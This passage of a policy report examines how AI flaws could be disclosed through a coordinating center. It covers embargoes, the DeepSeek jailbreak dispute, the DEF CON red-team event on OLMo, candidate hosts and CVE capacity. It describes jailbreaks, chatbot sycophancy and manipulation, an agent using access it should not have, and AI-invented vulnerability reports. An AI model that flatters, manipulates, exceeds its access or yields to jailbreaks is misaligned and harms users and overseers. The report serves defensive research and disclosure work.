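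Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe bugs, but Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for the deadline, because a severe bug is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. Severity may instead be a reason to describe an AI flaw only in outline, however long the embargo. If a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a biological weapon and no developer can block it reliably, publishing the prompt after 30 days would mostly help people who want to misuse it.

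### Flaws that call for different treatment

Transluce classifies most of what it finds in AI systems as "behavioral flaws", such as sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them), manipulation, and bad responses to people in mental distress. It decides case by case whether to publish these findings and whether to warn the developer first.

To decide when to publish a flaw, the center considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether secrecy would help the public. For sycophancy, early publication is often better because nobody has a complete fix, an attacker learns little from hearing that a chatbot flatters people, and users who know about the flattery can discount it or choose another product.

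The painkiller flaw is a less clear case. Company A could probably add a filter within days, which favors a short period of private warning. But while the flaw stays secret, the patients at risk don't know that the advice may be wrong. A center might give the companies a week, then publish a general warning and release the exact prompt later.

Transluce's 60-day limit applies to what it calls security vulnerabilities. These include ordinary software weaknesses and a small number of severe safeguard failures, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request. Transluce's definition also requires that a specific and feasible technical fix exist. Many jailbreaks would not meet this requirement if "fix" meant more than making them rarer, so deciding whether a flaw counts as a security vulnerability will sometimes require judgment.

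Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, so no embargo is long enough to protect everyone. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious users under an exception for dangerous information, especially when nobody can patch the model. The public could still learn that the flaw exists and which models have it.

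If a jailbreak works on many models, publishing the prompt would give it to anyone with an old copy of a vulnerable open-weight model, even if every company with a hosted chatbot has blocked it. The center would have to decide whether one such model justifies withholding the details from everybody.

### Who decides whether something is a flaw

DeepSeek, the only company with a statement on file in the 2025 case, disputed the report. It argued that the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the reporter's example, so no real information had leaked. It called the problem an ordinary jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving its safeguards.

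CERT/CC published the statement and lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, but the advisory's main text still names DeepSeek among the products that both jailbreaks affect. CERT/CC's policy is to print vendors' statements even when it disagrees with them, which leaves readers to decide whether that jailbreak affects DeepSeek.

Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to settle disputes between companies and researchers over flaw reports. The company would first check whether the examples support the report, then whether the behavior falls outside the intent and scope stated in the model's card. It may also reject a report because the sample is biased. The researcher can appeal any rejection to the panel. If the company's defense rests on confidential data, the panel can examine the data without passing it to the researcher. Cattell and colleagues expect appeals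 to be uncommon, because companies and researchers settle most software cases between themselves.

The panel could also consider uses that a card doesn't cover. Suppose Company B's card doesn't mention medicine, but many people ask its chatbot about medication doses. The panel could treat this as a common use, recommend that Company B add it to the card, or decide that the behavior is dangerous enough to publish even though it is out of scope.

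Cattell and colleagues planned to try the process at DEF CON in August 2024, with independent experts mediating disputes. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The event mainly tested the vendor's side of the process. Staff from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor and judged the reports, while volunteers helped participants make their case. McGregor and colleagues describe no appeals to an independent panel.

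Most reports went back to their authors at the first check. The most common reason was that they showed a single bad output of a familiar kind rather than a pattern. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains the objection: if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 guesses on average to find a failure.

After half a day, the judges raised the bounty for a demonstrated pattern from $50 to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single good example. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges soon excluded jailbreaks from the $50 bounty. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later exclusion frustrating, but he learned to document patterns and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

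Judging also required knowledge that a security team might not have. The judges consulted legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. They did not rule out any topic as too specialized, but McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a certain use should consider prohibiting that use.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The card could be read as supporting this use, so the judges accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. That is a valid outcome under Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw. The change warns people who read the card carefully, but it doesn't stop the model from giving bad legal advice.

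## Who could run the center and whether it could cope

No organization yet does the whole job that Longpre and Appel proposed, but several do parts of it.

| Possible host | What it offers | What it lacks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Staff who already negotiate with vendors and publish advisories | A remit beyond security, and probably enough analysts | The US government funds its parent institute |
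| FLARE-AI on its own | A common form and a list of recipients | Anyone to follow up on a report | There are no coordinators to pay |
| Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse | Official backing and links to critical infrastructure | A remit for flaws in AI systems, and researchers' trust | The US government |
| Frontier Model Forum | A working private channel between six large developers | Outside reporters, smaller developers and public reports | The AI industry |

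### CERT/CC and its AI team

CERT/CC is the closest existing organization to such a center. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, where CERT/CC's experts and Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team will review them. Carnegie Mellon University says they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators if a report warrants it. McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says they can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. CERT/CC takes reports about any company's systems, and its form is one of three in Longpre and colleagues' comparison that let reporters stay anonymous.

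CERT/CC handles only vulnerabilities, though, so it probably wouldn't take the painkiller flaw. It could widen its scope, but it would then need people who can judge a drug dose or measure demographic bias.

CERT/CC may not have enough people for its present work. VINCE is also the intake system for Gold Eagle, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts to handle a program of that size. Without more money, CERT/CC could take weeks or months to review a report. The same analysts would have to divide their time between AI flaws and ordinary software bugs.

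### FLARE-AI without a center

Because FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, a hacker who broke into it would find little to steal. But it also has nobody to agree on an embargo with seven companies, follow up with the ones that don't reply, or retest their chatbots afterward. The researcher would save a day of filling in forms but would still have to manage weeks of correspondence.

Nobody would stop a malicious reporter from reaching the recipients either. Longpre and colleagues warn that people could abuse the dissemination system if it lacks proper access controls. For instance, someone could send a made-up report to dozens of companies at once.

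FLARE-AI makes more sense as the front end of a center than as a substitute for one. Its code is open source, so any host could adopt it, and its developers say they want to connect existing reporting networks rather than replace them.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, under an executive order from June. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

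Gold Eagle handles weaknesses that AI models find in ordinary software, such as a bug in a bank's payment system, while the proposed center would handle flaws in the AI models themselves. Their work overlaps only when the bug is in an AI company's own software.

The design is still relevant, because Gold Eagle has to sort many reports and get each to the right people. Reports arrive through VINCE, where software analyzes and ranks them before passing them to CERT/CC for possible disclosure. CISA says the system will also validate reports and remove duplicates. Gold Eagle then helps prioritize patches and tell users about them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch the administration hadn't said which agency would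 oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month later were mostly doubtful. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in, because companies were already doing the work well. He also pointed out that Congress had assigned CISA to raise awareness about vulnerabilities, and he would rather rebuild that agency. Moussouris objected to Treasury being in charge. She said that researchers and vendors have trusted CERT/CC for decades and that Treasury has no such relationships.

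Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expected few people to report to the clearinghouse first. He saw it as the place to take vulnerabilities that need national coordination. Chainguard has its own coordination project, so he isn't neutral, but his prediction would probably hold for an AI center too. A researcher who finds a flaw in one chatbot would still write to its developer, and the center would mainly get cases that affect several companies.

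Lorenc was more positive about the government's ability to tell people what to do. An AI center might need the government's help with this. For example, if a model gives dangerous medical advice, a health agency could reach hospitals that have never heard of CERT/CC.

### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum already shares the kind of information a center would route. Meserole (2026), its executive director, described it to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. By February 2026 they had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which gives no figures.

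The Forum has solved a legal problem any host would face. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law or giving away trade secrets. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that limits what members share and what they may do with it. For example, a company may use another member's jailbreak to improve its own safeguards or test its own models for safety.

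The Forum deliberately limits sharing among its members to vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities that relate to the most serious risks from advanced AI. A biased image generator would presumably fall outside that scope. Its membership also leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X, three of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified about the two jailbreaks in 2025. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other developers, but it would still have a conflict of interest if it had to publish embarrassing reports about the companies that support it.

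Several other industry plans are less advanced:

- **AI-ISAC.** An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) passes security warnings among organizations in one sector, such as water or healthcare. The White House announced one for AI in the summer of 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security in the lead. In February 2026 a CISA official called it "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).
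- **SAFE.** The Shared AI Findings Exchange is a draft proposal from August 2026 by an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and SAFE would notify anyone affected. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, adds that no single vendor could control its findings.
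- **A self-regulatory body.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on one modeled on the organization that oversees US brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If it made answering flaw reports a condition of membership, it would have a power that none of the other hosts has.

Among these plans, SAFE best matches the center because it promises independent governance. But SAFE would take reports from organizations that run AI systems about their own incidents, while the center would hear mostly from outsiders, who often have a prompt that triggers a flaw but no incident to describe.

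### Reports of dangerous abilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for a different purpose. A coordinator inside the US government would collect evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help to design a pathogen or carry out cyberattacks. It would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for that kind of threat.

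A dangerous ability, such as being very good at finding software vulnerabilities, may be something the developer intended rather than a flaw, so the response often has to happen outside the model. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers before release that a model is skilled at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use that skill to protect critical infrastructure before attackers get a similar capability.

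Some reports would belong in both systems. If a jailbreak gets usable instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot, the developer needs to know about the jailbreak, and the government needs to know that the model can write the instructions. A center could send each the relevant part.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that either a standards agency, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or the Frontier Model Forum lead the work on common terms for these reports. The experts they interviewed often complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much to avoid liability for omissions, or too little if they doubted that the law would protect them.

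### How well CVE captures AI flaws

The argument for CERT/CC as host assumes that the existing system for reporting software vulnerabilities can handle AI flaws. One test is to count the AI flaws it has recorded so far. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025.

| Type of record | Share | Approximate number |
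|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks aimed at AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

So about two-thirds of the AI-related records concern conventional bugs in AI software. The figures depend on the agents' judgment, and some CVE entries contain little detail to judge from. They also don't measure how many AI flaws exist, since researchers may report most of them elsewhere or not at all. But they show that CVE has had limited practice with the cases a center would mostly handle, although Maugeri finds more such cases from 2024 onward.

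Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the mismatch is fundamental. When an AI agent uses access that it shouldn't have, he told Muncaster, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He is often right that there is no patch, but an identifier can still be useful, for instance when seven companies are working on the same jailbreak. It is harder to decide when two jailbreaks should have different identifiers.

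OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained temporary authority to issue CVE identifiers, but only for vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. The authority is therefore of little use for handling flaws in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Too many reports

A center would open at a bad time, during a surge in vulnerability reports that Cybersecurity Dive attributes to AI models finding bugs and writing reports. Lindsey Cerkovnik, head of CISA's vulnerability response team, said at DEF CON that her team had between 360 and 400 cases open at once in August 2026. At the same event, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, the code-hosting company, said GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year, which she believed was a record for any issuer.

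CISA's caseload gives a rough idea of what a center could handle. On average, the number of open cases equals the number of new cases per day times the number of days each stays open. If a center could manage 400 cases at a time and each took 45 days, it could accept about nine a day, or 3,200 a year. If it kept cases open for 90 days to retest the fixes, it could accept about 1,600 a year. If each flaw affected seven companies, 400 open cases would mean 2,800 conversations with companies.

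Nobody knows how many reports would arrive. The DEF CON event in 2024 produced 200 reports about a single model in two days, more than ten times the rate this imaginary center could accept. Participants were earning bounties, so that rate isn't typical, but it shows how quickly a queue could form.

Many reports could also be false. Ficorilli described the first four months of 2026 as full of "AI slop", meaning inaccurate reports written by AI. Since then, she said, the models have produced mostly valid reports, but the bad ones have become harder to recognize. Checking a convincing report can take so long that a maintainer may make the suggested change instead.

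Two news reports from August and October 2026 suggest that validation is still a problem, although Lorenc thinks worries about it are now somewhat outdated because organizations have learned to use the newer models better. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found that an AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one GitHub repository, yet they had reached the US government's official database. By October, some open-source maintainers had stopped accepting AI-generated security reports altogether, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026).

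A false report about a chatbot may be easier to catch than one about software. If the report includes the exact prompt, the center can run it 200 times and count the bad answers, without an expert having to read any code. FLARE-AI doesn't require the prompt, but a center could review reports with a working prompt first.

Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones because somebody has to act on them, and screening out the false ones doesn't reduce that work. Moussouris advised Gold Eagle to accept that one organization can handle far less than all the important software. For an AI center, this probably means starting with severe flaws that affect several developers.

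### Dependence on one sponsor

CISA is the only sponsor of the CVE program, and its contract with MITRE to run the program nearly expired in April 2025. A year later Cerkovnik said contracts and funding were secure and that funding had "never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In August 2026 she said again that the program was financially sound.

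Her statements are compatible with the near-lapse if the problem was renewing the contract rather than finding the money. But a late renewal could have been as disruptive as a budget cut for everyone who relied on CVE. Katie Noble, who sits on the program's board and works at Intel, raised a different worry in August, when she said she didn't think CVE could keep up with the number of vulnerabilities.

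An AI center with one sponsor could lose its funding during an embargo, when several companies know about a flaw but the public doesn't. Funding from several governments and foundations would reduce this risk. Funding from AI companies would also reduce it, but it would make the center depend on the organizations whose flaws it publishes.

### A target for attackers

A center that holds reports of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

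Government systems can be breached too. In November 2026, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious financial activity took some systems offline after a break-in (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). There is no sign that the incident affected Gold Eagle, whose reports arrive through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

Stolen reports of AI flaws could be especially easy to use. An attacker often has to do further work to exploit a software weakness, but may only need to paste a jailbreak into a chat window.

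FLARE-AI addresses the risk of theft by storing nothing, but a center that did the same couldn't match duplicate reports or check whether an old flaw had returned. It could instead limit its searchable record to the affected systems, the dates and a general description, and keep the exact prompts in a separate system that few people can open. Someone who stole the searchable record would then learn that a flaw exists but not how to use it.

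### Whether companies would take part

Companies have reasons not to take part. The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing soon loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. US companies used to discuss threats with the government in a council that protected them from some of these risks. The Department of Homeland Security's replacement for that council omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

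*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports similar arguments about a proposed federal database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said reporting could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit that called for the database, replied that a company that learned from reports and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That reply works for companies that fix their flaws, but if a company received a warning and did nothing, the record would help whoever sued it.

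The center would need less cooperation from companies than an incident database does, because outsiders would supply the reports. A company that refused to join would still receive a notice and a publication date. But it could refuse to say which apps use its model, or to test the model with a prompt that had worked on a competitor's. The center would then have to run the test itself and might never find all the apps.

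It is not clear that any US or EU law requires a developer to answer an outside researcher's flaw report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which Longpre and colleagues cite, covers incident reports about high-risk AI systems. Companies send those reports to the authorities after something has gone wrong, so a flaw that hasn't hurt anybody wouldn't normally trigger one. The White House's AI Action Plan says the government should promote incident response for AI, but it is a policy document, not a law. For now, a center would have to rely mainly on its publication date to get developers to respond.

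### The burden on small developers

A large AI company can connect its own systems to FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports and sort the reports automatically. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor large organizations, while smaller developers would find the system harder to adopt.

FLARE-AI can also send reports by email, so recipients don't have to build a connection to its system. Reproducing and fixing a flaw takes more work, and a company with five employees has to do it by the same deadline as Google. A center could run the tests itself and send small developers the results with a suggested filter, much as CERT/CC sometimes helps vendors test a patch. The center's funders would then pay for part of the work.

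### Who decides what is acceptable

Software companies and researchers usually agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to steal a customer's passwords, but they may disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion or when flattery becomes harmful. Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behavior, and that others may dispute theirs. An organization that adopts their software can replace its categories, but it must then make those choices itself.

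Who runs the center affects which reports it treats as flaws. A government agency that listed a chatbot's political answers as a flaw would be judging speech, and its standards could change after an election. An industry body might be too lenient with its members. An independent nonprofit would have fewer such conflicts, but companies could ignore it more easily.

A center could avoid some of these judgments by forwarding a disputed report and publishing the company's reply next to it, as CERT/CC did with DeepSeek. It would still have to decide which reports deserved its staff's time. Publishing its rules for doing so would at least let researchers and companies see why it had put one flaw ahead of another.
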